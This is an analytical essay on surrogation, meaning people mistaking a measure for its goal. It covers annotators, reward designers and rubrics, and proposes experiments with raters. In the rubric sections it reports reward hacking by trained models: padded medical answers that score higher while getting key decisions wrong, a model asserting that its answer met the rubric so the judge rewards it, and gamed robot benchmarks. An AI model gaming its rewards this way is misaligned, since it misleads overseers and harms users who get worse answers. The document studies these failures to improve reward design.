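The team needs a measure it can hide, which rules out length because anyone can see it. A "thoroughness score" would work if it counts how many points on a checklist an answer mentions, whether or not it gets them right. For each question, the team writes one correct answer and one that mentions more points but contains a serious error. Both should be about equally long, so that raters can't easily guess the score. In an equal number of other pairs, the correct answer also has the higher score, so that raters can't learn to pick the lower score every time.

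Every rater sees the error marked and explained, reads guidelines that put correctness first, and answers a short quiz on both. The team then randomly assigns each rater to one of four groups.

| | Flat pay | Bonus for each point the chosen answer scores |
|---|---|---|
| Score hidden | Wrong choices show carelessness or doubt about the marked error | Raters may guess which answer scores higher |
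| Score shown | More wrong choices than with the score hidden suggest surrogation | Incentive, surrogation or both |

The comparison between the two flat-pay groups matters most, because they differ only in whether raters see the score. In the bonus groups, the team should end the bonus partway through and continue with flat pay, to see which raters switch to choosing the correct answers. At the end, all raters estimate how often the answer with the higher score was the correct one. The true figure is 50%, so a group that sees the scores and estimates 70% has come to overrate the measure.

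Such a test is affordable. Suppose raters on flat pay choose the wrong answer 10% of the time when the score is hidden and 20% when they see it. An 80% chance of detecting that difference requires 196 independent choices per group. But if each rater judges ten conflict pairs and the correlation between choices by the same rater is 0.2, each group needs 2.8 times as many choices, or about 55 raters. Four groups of that size, 220 raters in all, would cost $3,300 in wages before bonuses if each rater worked for an hour at $15.

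To test whether annotators favour length itself, the team can use a method from *Judging the Judges* (2026), which tested AI models as judges. One comparison sets a complete answer against the same answer with padding, and another sets it against a version with the end cut off. A judge influenced only by length picks the longer text both times, while one judging quality rejects the cut version but doesn't prefer the padded one. Three of the AI judges nearly always chose the complete answer over the cut version but still favoured padding, while Claude slightly disfavoured it.

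A positive result from the conflict pairs would be more informative than a negative one, because marking the error makes it fairly clear to raters which answer the team wants, and some who would normally follow the score may choose correctly during the test. But if hardly anyone on flat pay picks the wrong answer even with the score in view, the team's bad labels probably come from errors that raters didn't find, and it should spend its money on fact-checking.

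## Do people who write reward functions and rubrics lose sight of the goal?

Reward designers resemble the managers in the accounting studies more than annotators do. A designer chooses a measure, watches how a model scores on it and adjusts the work accordingly. But managers usually get their measures from the firm, while designers write their own and should know better than anyone where those measures fall short. Researchers have found many faulty reward functions and rubrics, but a fault doesn't show that the designer confused the measure with the goal, and researchers have rarely recorded what designers were thinking.

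### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) tries actions, receives points according to a reward function and learns to collect as many points as it can. The simplest reward function gives points only for reaching the goal, but these may come too rarely for the agent to learn from. Designers therefore often add points for steps that seem to lead towards the goal, a practice called reward shaping, and adjust them by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and reported that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

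The researchers also watched 30 people design reward functions. The participants, mostly PhD students who had studied or used reinforcement learning, had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again. The goal was for it to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. Participants chose a learning algorithm and set the points the agent received for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither. They earned $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten on the true goal.

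A reward of 1 point whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise matches this goal exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. But 97% of participants used a more elaborate reward function, and 16 of the 30 submitted one that misstated the task.

One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. If the food is nine steps from the water, the agent has a 39% chance of reaching it before getting thirsty again. If it does, it eats for an average of about nine steps, at 1 point each, and then loses about nine points walking back hungry and thirsty. Staying at the water earns 0.3 points on nearly every step, so the agent earns the most points by staying there to drink and never eating.

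Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by ranking how good each state was, as this one did, and only 30% mentioned that points accumulate. This looks like attribute substitution, since judging which state is better is much easier than predicting what an agent will do to maximize its total over 200 steps. Participants knew the goal and could earn a bonus by meeting it, so neither hidden information nor financial incentives explain the mistake. Because they thought aloud, the study provides evidence of how designers reason as well as what they produce.

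This still falls short of surrogation, because someone can misjudge what a reward function will produce without mistaking the reward for the goal. Surrogation would mean being satisfied with the agent because its reward is high, even though it never eats. Half the participants pointed out an error before changing their numbers, which suggests that they were still comparing the agent's behaviour with what they wanted.

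Booth and colleagues also found that 15 of 22 participants had overfitted their reward function, meaning that an earlier attempt worked clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is weaker evidence that they lost sight of the goal than it sounds. The bonus depended on how the reward function worked with the participant's own algorithm, so participants had no reason to make it work with the others. The threshold for "clearly better" was also fairly low, an average of four more steps without hunger out of 200, and each participant had several chances to cross it.

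### Driving rewards that give more points for a crash

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on self-driving cars and examined ten in detail. For nine of the ten, they could compare the points a car would get for crashing halfway to its destination with the points for staying parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave more points for the crash.

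The other two failed a stricter test, which asks how much risk of a crash a reward function accepts. Let *G* be the total points for a trip. The test finds the chance of success *p* at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which success is worth 10 points, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. This reward function favours driving over staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. None of the nine published reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, although one was for a racing game, where real-world safety hardly matters.

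These two tests are among eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose. Failing any of the first four reveals a problem with the reward function, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for a way of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, instead of for outcomes |
| Order of preference | The reward ranks two trips the opposite way from nearly everyone |
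| Tolerance of risk | The reward accepts more danger than people would |
| Loopholes | The agent earns points through bad behaviour, such as driving in circles |
| Missing attributes | Something that matters, such as passenger comfort, earns nothing |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same damage |
| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward to improve the agent's performance |
| Incomplete description | The publication omits part of the task's rules |

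The designers probably didn't think a crash was better than a parked car. In most of the closely examined papers with shaped rewards, they judged their cars by measures other than the reward, which they would have had little reason to do if they had mistaken the reward for the goal. They more likely missed the problem because they only needed the reward to produce acceptable driving. All eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward until the agent drove well enough, which wouldn't necessarily reveal that a crash earned more points than staying parked.

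Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. A designer may tune shaping rewards that are kept separate from the true reward, or may change the true reward because watching the agent has changed their view of what the goal should be. To an observer, the second case can look the same as surrogation, because in both cases the designer's stated goal moves closer to what the agent already does.

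An older paper, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), allows for designers' honest mistakes. It suggests that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. The grid experiment supports this view. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 stated the task correctly when food and water were close together, but only 14 did when they were far apart.

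### From checking rewards to automating them

Muslimani and colleagues expressed the check on preferences as a coefficient. A person ranks some trips, and the coefficient is the share of pairs that the reward function orders the same way as the person minus the share it orders the opposite way, adjusted for ties. If the person ranks success above parking and parking above a crash, but the reward function reverses the last two, the coefficient is 2/3 − 1/3, or about 0.33.

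Eleven practitioners then chose between reward functions for the same food-and-water task. When they could see the coefficient, their success rate in picking functions that trained good agents rose by 41%. This fits the idea that designers still care about the goal but can't tell from the numbers alone when a reward function misses it. However, they may just have followed the coefficient, as people in the driving-game experiment followed the points on their screens. The result would look the same either way, because following the coefficient led to better choices in this task.

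Since then, researchers have given much of the trial and error to language models, which write a reward function, train an agent with it, examine the results and revise the function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared such methods on simulated robots. Of 67 agents trained on a humanoid benchmark, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and raters judged the movements of all nine unnatural. Another robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

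The raters were two of the authors, who knew what the study was about, but few people would call these results good. The researchers also wrote two simple programs that earned a similar reward on the humanoid benchmark by hopping backwards or rocking in place. This shows that the benchmark's reward was flawed, but it doesn't show what the people who wrote the reward believed.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

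For language models, the most common hand-written reward in 2025 and 2026 is a rubric. An AI judge reads an answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the verdicts as follows, where *w* is the weight of a criterion and *g* is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

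A criterion with a negative weight describes something to avoid, so an answer earns those points by not doing it.

An invented rubric for the prompt "My baby has a fever" gives 5 points for saying that a baby under three months needs urgent care, and 2 points each for explaining how to take a temperature, recommending fluids and listing warning signs. Recommending aspirin loses 3 points. Totals can run from −3 to 11 and are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An answer that gives only the urgent advice scores (5 + 3)/14, or 0.57. An answer that leaves out the urgent advice but covers the three 2-point items scores (6 + 3)/14, or 0.64.

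In a typical set-up, the model writes eight answers to each prompt, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. If these two answers were in the same group, training would favour the one without the urgent advice. The weights and the formula allow tips on fluids to make up for missing an emergency, though the designer may never have thought that they could.

### Nine ways a rubric can fail

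Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, used experts' critiques of 85 real rubrics to sort rubric faults into nine types. They then deliberately added these faults to 60 expert-written rubrics for professional and computing tasks.

| Defect | What is wrong | How the researchers introduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Words such as "clear" have no stated standard | Removed the concrete standard |
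| Ungrounded verification | The judge must check a fact without a reference | Removed the reference or procedure |
| Bundled criteria | One item contains several requirements | Merged two criteria |
| Missing criteria | No item covers something the task requires | Deleted criteria |
| Rigidity | An item is stricter than the task | Demanded an exact wording or method |
| Redundancy | Two items score the same thing | Added a paraphrase |
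| Misalignment | An item serves the wrong objective | Substituted a related but unrequested aim |
| Hackability | Surface features earn top marks | Substituted a keyword, count or length |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor items outweigh essential ones | Moved points to minor items |

The first eight defects produced 720 damaged rubrics. For each one, the researchers calculated 17 properties, many of them from an AI model's ratings. For example, the model played five experts who voted on whether each criterion was essential. On the 480 rubrics with about half their criteria damaged, a simple statistical classifier identified the defect from the changes in these properties 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Claude Opus 4.8, asked to read a rubric and name its defect, was right 56.7% of the time.

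That comparison favours the classifier, which had information about how each damaged rubric differed from its original. Claude saw only one version of each rubric and also had to recognise undamaged ones, which it did only 18% of the time. Designers don't normally have a perfect original to compare with either, so their position is more like Claude's.

Aich and colleagues also found possible faults in the experts' original rubrics. In 10 of the 48 rubrics whose weights they could assess, criteria with more points tended to be less essential according to the panel, which was an AI model playing experts. This resembles the earlier prediction that designers give too many points to concrete items, but it doesn't test that prediction, because nobody asked the experts who wrote the rubrics which criteria mattered most. Those experts may also have had good reasons for their weights.

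AI models don't agree well on what counts as a defect. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) had five models look for an earlier version of the same defects in rubrics that physicians had written for a medical benchmark. The share of rubrics each model called hackable ranged from 1.6% to 41.9%. Dixit and Hosseini also split criteria of the form "at least one of the following" into separate items, which lowered scores on the affected conversations by 8 to 16 points. They acknowledge that the physician may have intended the original form.

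Some projects have people check one another's rubrics. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), a second clinician reviewed each rubric for badly chosen weights and missing criteria. But the project kept a task only if three leading models averaged below 60% on it. Scores can be low because the case is hard or because the rubric is wrong, so this filter may have kept faulty rubrics at a higher rate than sound ones.

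### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the clearest case of a rubric score rising while answer quality fell. After researchers trained a small model on medical rubrics, its score on a benchmark's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria for whether an answer gets the key decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model's answers were four times as long. Told "My baby has a fever", it replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

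The researchers could see the problem in the reward before training. Naming one more medical item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. When they grouped the same criteria so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it, the trained model recovered a third of the lost quality. Much of the damage therefore came from adding up the points, a common convention that someone can follow without being wrong about medicine.

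Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar split. Three leading AI models preferred the trained model's medical answers 85.8% of the time when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's 78.4% of the time when they judged without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. One reason, the researchers note, is that it's easier to list what an answer should include than all the ways it could go wrong, so a designer can write a lopsided rubric even while aware of the problem.

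Judges that give credit too easily are part of the problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained the medical model with a weak judge, the share of newly earned credit that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model learned to include a statement that its answer met the rubric even when the requested derivation was missing, and the judge could reward that statement. Engineers have responded by hiding some criteria at random during training, as in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), or by repairing rubrics before training, as in *RubricArmor* (2026).

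Neither medical study provides much evidence about human designers, because both trained models on rubrics from RubricHub, a largely automated collection. Neither had clinicians compare answers from before and after training. In the first study, physicians wrote the criteria, but an AI model applied them. The effect also depends on the subject. On writing tasks, AI judges working without a rubric nearly always preferred the model trained on rubrics.

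However, the best evidence from human experts suggests that rubrics can stay close to the goal. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, using rubrics that another model had extracted from published papers. Machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans and preferred the trained model's plan for 70% of the research goals. They also approved 84% of the rubric items. Goel and colleagues limited the length of the plans and gave credit for a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan had no general fault, such as vagueness. These precautions may explain the better result, though nobody tested the plans by carrying them out.

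### Tuning a rubric until the benchmark rises

Suppose a designer writes ten rubrics, trains a small model on each and keeps the rubric whose model scores highest on a benchmark. If the models' true quality and the benchmark's random error both have a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner will score about 2.2 points above the average. Only half of that lead reflects higher true quality, which is an example of the basic type of Goodhart effect. Choosing the winner is still reasonable, because the designer can expect a better model from it than from a rubric picked at random.

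Whether this is surrogation or a reasonable bet depends on how much improvement the designer expects. Expecting 1.1 points is reasonable because it reflects an understanding of what the benchmark can show, but a designer who expects the full 2.2 is treating the score as quality itself.

The bet is riskier if the benchmark shares the rubric's faults. In the medical study with the falling scores, both the training rubrics and the main benchmark rewarded answers for covering many points. A designer who watched only that benchmark would have seen a gain of more than five points and kept the rubric. That decision would be careless in medicine, but it could still rest on an honest inference from incomplete evidence. It would become surrogation if the designer also saw that the model now got far fewer key decisions right, knew that these mattered more, and still considered it the better model.

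The researchers who publish such failures have evidently kept the goal in mind, since they looked for a gap between the score and the quality of the answers. But they don't represent designers in general, because designers who had surrogated would be unlikely to look for one. A lab could learn more by asking its designers, before each independent evaluation, how much of the benchmark gain they expect to hold up. Designers who keep predicting that all of it will, even after earlier gains have shrunk, are probably surrogating.

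## Would giving raters a say in choosing the goal help?

If people keep a goal in mind better when they chose it themselves, a developer could improve its labels by letting annotators help decide what makes one response better than another. One study of managers supports this idea, but others suggest that people also become attached to what they choose and judge it too favorably.

### Choosing a strategy and discussing one

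*Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013) distinguishes two ways of involving managers in a firm's strategy. They can select it, or they can deliberate about it, weighing the options without necessarily making the decision. If a bank could compete on friendly service or on low fees, a branch manager who decides on service has selected the strategy, while one who compares the two options but leaves the decision to head office has only deliberated.

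Choi, Hecht and Tayler predicted that selecting the strategy would reduce surrogation, and it did. They were surprised that deliberation did not reduce it, because deliberating is a large part of how people select a strategy.

Attribute substitution doesn't easily explain the result for deliberation. If people replace the goal with the score because the score comes to mind more easily, spending an afternoon thinking about service should make service easier to recall. Perhaps choosing works through commitment instead, because a manager who picked service has a personal stake in whether customers get it. Timing could also explain the result, since people may deliberate long before they make the decisions in which they surrogate. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* found that people who surrogated less took longer to respond. Annotators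 may therefore benefit more from thinking longer about a hard pair than from a meeting about the guidelines the week before.

The managers in the 2013 study selected the strategy, though Akinyele summarises the finding as advice to involve managers in choosing "strategy measures". In labeling, raters would be choosing a goal if they decided that medical answers should above all be safe, and a measure if they decided to award two points for a dosage limit. The 2013 result gives no direct reason to expect that choosing the measure would help.

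### Is choice necessary, or sufficient?

Choi and colleagues concluded in 2013 that involvement in the actual choice appears to be "both a necessary and sufficient condition" for mitigating surrogation. "Necessary" is too strong if taken literally, because other experiments found other ways to reduce surrogation. Choi and colleagues had already found less of it when pay depended on several measures than when it depended on one. Bentley found less when people could explain their results in words, and *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) found that flexible measurement systems helped under some conditions. Choi and colleagues more plausibly meant that, among ways of involving managers in strategy, only an actual choice works. But they compared choice only with deliberation, not with other kinds of involvement, such as asking people to explain the strategy to a colleague.

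Even the narrower claim depends on treating a null result as proof that deliberation has no effect, but small experiments often miss moderate effects. If deliberation cut the share of people who surrogate from 50% to 40%, an experiment with 40 people in each group would detect the difference only about 15% of the time.

It is hard to establish that choosing is "sufficient" because people who choose normally deliberate first and also get the strategy they prefer. Deliberation may be useless alone but still help someone who then makes the decision. Some people who are given a strategy would have picked the other one, and they might look only at the score because they don't care much for the goal. To separate the effect of choosing from the effect of getting a preferred strategy, an experimenter could give some people the strategy they already preferred without letting them choose it. The act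 of choosing may also matter, since YouGov, the polling company, cites a 2009 study by Sharot and colleagues in which people felt more positive about options after selecting them.

The same finding suggests a drawback, because people who like an option more after choosing it may also overrate how well it is working.

### People go easy on what they chose

In *The Balanced Scorecard as a Strategy-Evaluation Tool*, Tayler (2010) had managers judge a strategic initiative from its scorecard results. Those who had helped select the initiative thought it more successful than those who had not, although the scorecard results were the same. The explanation is motivated reasoning, the tendency to interpret evidence as supporting the conclusion one wants to reach.

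Tayler also varied how the scorecard presented its measures. Some managers saw them as a causal chain, in which each measure leads to the next (for example, better training leads to faster service, which brings customers back). This framing didn't remove the bias on its own, but the bias shrank when managers had also helped select the measures. Managers probably find it harder to dismiss a disappointing number after agreeing in advance that it was a fair test.

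This remedy may be a poor one for surrogation. Tayler's experiment treats the scorecard as the fair standard, so a manager who trusts it more counts as less biased. In the surrogation experiments, the problem is trusting the scorecard too much. A manager who helps pick the survey and then believes every score it produces would look less biased in Tayler's experiment but would look like a case of surrogation in the others.

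Handoko and Wehartaty (2017), in *Strategic Balanced Scorecard Implementation in Controlling Bias and Conflict*, repeated much of the experiment with business students in Surabaya, Indonesia, and analysed data from 120 of them. The students rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would recommend an initiative to the company's other restaurants. When the scorecard did not include the causal chain, the average rating was 59.06 among students who had no part in selecting the initiative and its measures, and 72.42 among those who had selected both (*p* = 0.006). The gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for such light involvement.

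The causal chain lowered the average among the involved students to 67.98, but the fall was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.425). The data are compatible with effects ranging from a fall of about 15 points, which would cancel the whole effect of involvement, to a rise of about 7. The experiment therefore confirms the bias but provides little evidence about the remedy. It also can't show whether the students were attached to the initiative or to the measures, because they selected both or neither.

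Some of the gap may come from reasonable expectations rather than bias. Someone who picks one initiative over another presumably has a reason to expect more from it, and that reason still counts after mixed results come in. As with the choice of strategy, separating the two would require a group that received its preferred initiative without choosing it.

Panggabean's 2015 dissertation, *The Balanced Scorecard as a strategy evaluation tool*, builds on Tayler's work and examines how the bias might arise. An eye tracker recorded where 66 accountants looked while they evaluated a new strategy from inconclusive scorecard results. About half had chosen the strategy from two options. Those who had chosen tended to jump to particular measures, while the others more often read the scorecard in order. Participants who jumped around were more likely to call the strategy a success.

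Jumping to particular measures can be reasonable. Panggabean notes a 1997 study in which experts who searched this way made more accurate forecasts. But a colleague's devil's-advocate memo questioning the assumptions behind the strategy led participants to read more of the scorecard in order. A labeling team could do something similar with little effort. If its raters have written a rule favouring answers that cite sources, someone else could add a page of examples in which the cited source doesn't support the claim.

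The studies are consistent with each other if the effect of giving people a choice depends on what they choose. Managers who choose a goal, such as satisfied customers, have a reason to ask whether customers are really satisfied. Managers who choose a way of reaching the goal, such as a loyalty scheme, want to believe it worked, and a good survey score lets them believe that. This is only one interpretation, because none of the studies compared the two kinds of choice directly. If it is right, a developer should let raters choose between goals but be more careful about letting them write the detailed rules.

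### Four ways to give raters a say

Developers could involve raters in several ways, but most would give them less choice than the managers in the 2013 study had. The predictions below are inferences from the manager studies.

| What raters do | Closest match among managers | Predicted effect on surrogation |
|---|---|---|
| Read the reasons behind the guidelines | Knowing the strategy without a say in it | Little |
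| Discuss the guidelines before the developer decides | Deliberation | Little |
| Vote on the goal | Selection, but shared with everyone else | Some, perhaps only among raters on the winning side |
| Write the guidelines | Selection of measures more than of the goal | Unclear, with a risk that raters overrate their own rules |

The prediction about reading reasons is the least certain. Banker, Chang and Pizzini found that detailed information about the strategy helped scorecard evaluators who had no say in choosing it. But their experiment examined which measures people use, and an evaluator can use the right measures and still mistake them for the goal. Reasons may therefore help raters choose among criteria without helping them notice when a criterion fails.

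Voting gives each person much less control than the branch manager had. If 200 raters vote and the result is 110 to 90, no single vote changed the outcome, and 90 people now work towards a goal they voted against. Those 90 may well care less about the goal than if nobody had asked them.

Raters who write guidelines spend most of their time on measures, because guidelines are mostly criteria and examples. The nearest evidence from firms is about motivation. Groen, Wouters and Wilderom (2012), in *Why do employees take more initiatives to improve their performance*, studied employees who had helped develop their own performance measures. More initiative is good for a firm if the measures are sound. But employees who had mistaken the measure for the goal would also work hard to raise it, so we can't infer from extra effort whether they kept the goal in mind.

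### What annotation projects do now

Some annotators already influence their guidelines, though they usually don't make any of the choices. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes the traditional procedure. Several people label the same documents in a pilot, the project team measures how often they agree, and someone revises the guidelines to remove ambiguities. Later annotators practise on documents with reference labels. If they don't agree well enough, the team retrains them or, preferably, revises the guidelines again.

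Under this procedure, a pilot annotator can change the guidelines just by disagreeing with a colleague. But the revisions are meant to make labels more consistent, and the annotators have no say in what the labels are for. If everyone in the pilot prefers long answers, there is no disagreement to prompt a revision.

Setting criteria in a group session gives people more of a say. *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines* (2025), a study of how learners write prompts, used such a session to set the criteria for a good prompt and for success at the task. Four annotators then applied a framework they already knew to twelve prompts, with two people reviewing each one. They agreed well, with kappas from 0.70 to 0.85 depending on the kind of prompting advice they were checking. This doesn't show that the session helped, because the study had no comparison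 group of annotators using criteria set by other people, and twelve prompts is a very small sample.

A better study would measure the quality of the labels, because people can enjoy taking part, or feel more responsible, without doing better work. Among the students who played division managers in Handoko and Wehartaty, those who had selected the initiative and measures rated their responsibility for the company's results at 82.87 out of 100, compared with 75.86 for the rest. Support for the involvement hypothesis was marginal (*p* = 0.057), and the experiment didn't test whether the more responsible students made better decisions. In a survey experiment, YouGov tested a similar link, between participants' experience and the reliability of their answers, and found no strong support for the effects it had predicted.

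Asking the public to write principles for an AI system wouldn't fill this gap either if other people or an AI judge then apply them, because the people who chose the goal would not be the ones at risk of confusing it with the measure. The principles might still be fairer, which is a good reason to ask the public.

### Raters come and go

Large labeling projects use many raters, and the group changes over time. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) compared people and language models at marking errors in text. The researchers wrote the guidelines in several rounds and then gave 230 crowdworkers a qualification task. They invited the 50 who did well enough, and 45 accepted. If all 230 had voted on the guidelines first, four-fifths of the voters would never have worked on the main task.

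If only the final 45 voted, they would probably favour the existing guidelines, because the researchers had selected them for marking errors roughly as those guidelines required. A developer that wants raters to make a real choice would have to ask them before screening them, or screen them for a skill both goals require, such as spotting a false statement.

Turnover matters less on short contracts. If a vendor replaces 10% of its raters each month, about half of those who voted are still there after six months, and just over a quarter after a year. On a six-week contract, most of them would stay to the end. A longer project could let each newcomer choose between two existing sets of guidelines, which gives everyone a choice without repeating the debate every month.

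### When the raters' goal isn't the developer's

A developer that lets raters choose may get a goal it doesn't want. Suppose that raters who simply receive the developer's goal pick the answer with the better score, and so the wrong answer, in 20% of conflict pairs. Letting them choose their own goal halves this to 10%. But their goal differs from the developer's, and in a share *d* of the pairs it also favours the answer that the developer considers worse. Raters now get all of those pairs wrong from the developer's point of view, as well as 10% of the others:

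$$\text{wrong labels} = d + 0.1\,(1-d)$$

If *d* is 15%, the raters get 23.5% of the pairs wrong, which is worse than before. Choice reduces errors only if the two goals disagree in fewer than about 11% of conflict pairs. These figures are invented, but in general, the less raters surrogated to begin with, the closer their goal has to be to the developer's for choice to help.

Raters who choose a different goal from the developer's may be right. If clinicians choose safety when the developer wanted reassurance, the developer should perhaps reconsider. But then the benefit comes from what clinicians know about medicine, and a developer could get it by consulting a few of them without giving every rater a vote.

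For some work, there is no goal to choose. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes hired annotators who checked whether the output of AI agents met given rubric items. The researchers picked the team that was most accurate in a pilot and instructed the annotators to give an evidence-based yes or no for the rubric, not to score overall quality. Like the clerk with the trade tickets, these annotators need to follow the measure, since marking an item as met because the work was good overall would spoil the labels.

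A developer can offer raters a real choice if it would be content with either option. For example, a company that collects ratings of home-repair answers might want some raters to judge whether a beginner could follow the advice safely, and others to judge whether it saves an experienced person time. It could let each rater choose between these projects and record which goal each label serves.

### A trial of choice

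The home-repair projects would also work well for an experiment, because the developer can let some raters choose the goal and assign it to the rest. A week beforehand, the developer would ask all recruits to rate several possible goals within a longer questionnaire, to learn which one each person prefers without making the question feel like a decision. It would then randomly assign raters to four groups. Raters in the first group would choose between the two goals. Those in the second would receive the goal they preferred, and those in the third would receive the other one. Those in the fourth would discuss both goals for twenty minutes before receiving the one they preferred.

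Everyone then judges conflict pairs for flat pay, with the thoroughness score visible and the error marked. The error in each pair should be serious under either goal, such as a step that leaves a live wire exposed, so that a wrong choice means the same thing in every group.

| Result | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Raters who chose make fewer wrong choices than those who received their preferred goal | Offer a real choice where it can accept either goal |
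| Those two groups do equally well, and both do better than raters with the other goal | Match raters to projects they like, without asking them to decide |
| Discussion works as well as choosing, and both beat simply receiving the preferred goal | Hold discussions, because the 2013 result for deliberation doesn't carry over |
| All four groups do about equally well | Spend the money on something else |

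The trial has to be fairly large, because small groups can appear to do equally well even when there is a real difference between them. With 55 raters per group, as in the earlier conflict-pair test, the trial could detect a fall in wrong choices from 20% to 10%. Detecting a fall from 20% to 15% takes about 250 raters per group, which would cost roughly $15,000 in wages if each rater worked for one hour at $15.

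Halfway through, the developer should switch every rater to the other goal and add pairs where the two goals favour different answers, such as a patient explanation with warnings and a correct three-line answer. If, after the switch, raters who chose the goal of saving experienced people time still prefer the short answer more often than raters who were assigned that goal, they have become attached to their choice. A developer that revises its guidelines every few weeks might then lose more from this attachment than it gains from less surrogation.

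The trial tests the most favourable case, in which each rater decides alone and gets what they choose. Testing a vote would be harder, because the developer would have to randomise whole teams and would need many more raters. If even a free individual choice doesn't change the labels, there is little reason to pay for that larger trial.

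## Would several measures help?

A developer who worries that raters mistake length for quality could have them score accuracy, relevance and tone as well. This should help for two reasons. First, a rater who sees several scores can't easily mistake any one of them for overall quality, and Choi and colleagues found less surrogation when pay depended on several measures. Second, averaging several imperfect measures cancels some of their errors, even when raters never confuse a measure with quality.

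Using several measures may keep raters from fixating on any one of them, but the measures can still share a bias. If the scores for accuracy, relevance and tone all rise with length, padding a response will raise its total.

### How far errors cancel

Suppose each of *k* measures equals the goal plus an error. Each error has variance *s*, and any two errors have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their sum then consists of *k* terms of size *s* and *k*(*k* − 1) terms of size *rs*. Averaging divides the sum by *k*, and so divides its variance by *k*²:

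$$\text{error variance of the average} = \frac{ks + k(k-1)rs}{k^2} = s\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right)$$

With *s* = 1 and independent errors, four measures reduce the error variance from 1 to 0.25. If *r* is 0.5, they reduce it only to 0.625. A hundred measures would reduce it to 0.505, and adding more would never bring it below 0.5.

Averaging several measures doesn't remove the error they share. Suppose each of four criteria has an error variance of 1, half from the same rater preference for longer answers and half from independent noise. Averaging the criteria cuts the noise variance from 0.5 to 0.125 but leaves the length error at 0.5. The average is more accurate than any single criterion, but length now accounts for 80% of its error variance instead of 50%. A model in training can't exploit random noise, but it can learn to write longer answers, so averaging mostly removes the less harmful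 part of the error.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured *r* for AI judges. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The formula above implies that *k* such judges are equivalent to *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent ones, or 2.18 for these nine. However many similar judges were added, the total would stay below 2.6. Varying the judges may not help much either. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and judges still shared errors when model family, prompt style and training seed were changed.

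Kohli's figures for human annotators were higher, between 4.03 and 5.79 depending on the dataset. But the right answer in these datasets was the majority vote of 100 people, so a mistake that most people make could not count as an error. If most raters like long answers, this method would miss that bias.

These studies looked at the number of judges, but a rubric usually has one judge who applies several criteria. The errors probably overlap more with a rubric, because a rater's general impression of an answer tends to influence each separate score (the halo effect).

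### Overlapping measures are hard to weigh

More measures also give people more chances to make mistakes. In an accounting dissertation, *Effects of Multiple Performance Measures, Multicollinearity, and Task Structure*, Farrell (2002) gave 101 participants records of product quality and customer satisfaction at 20 plants. They then predicted satisfaction at 20 other plants from the quality measures alone, and earned between $10 and $20 depending on their accuracy. Some participants had two quality measures and others had five, and the measures were either closely or weakly correlated. Farrell built the data so that two measures predicted satisfaction about as well as five.

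Farrell used each person's predictions to work out how much weight that person had put on each measure, then compared these weights with the best-fitting ones. People with five measures did worse than people with two when the measures were closely correlated, but not when they were weakly correlated.

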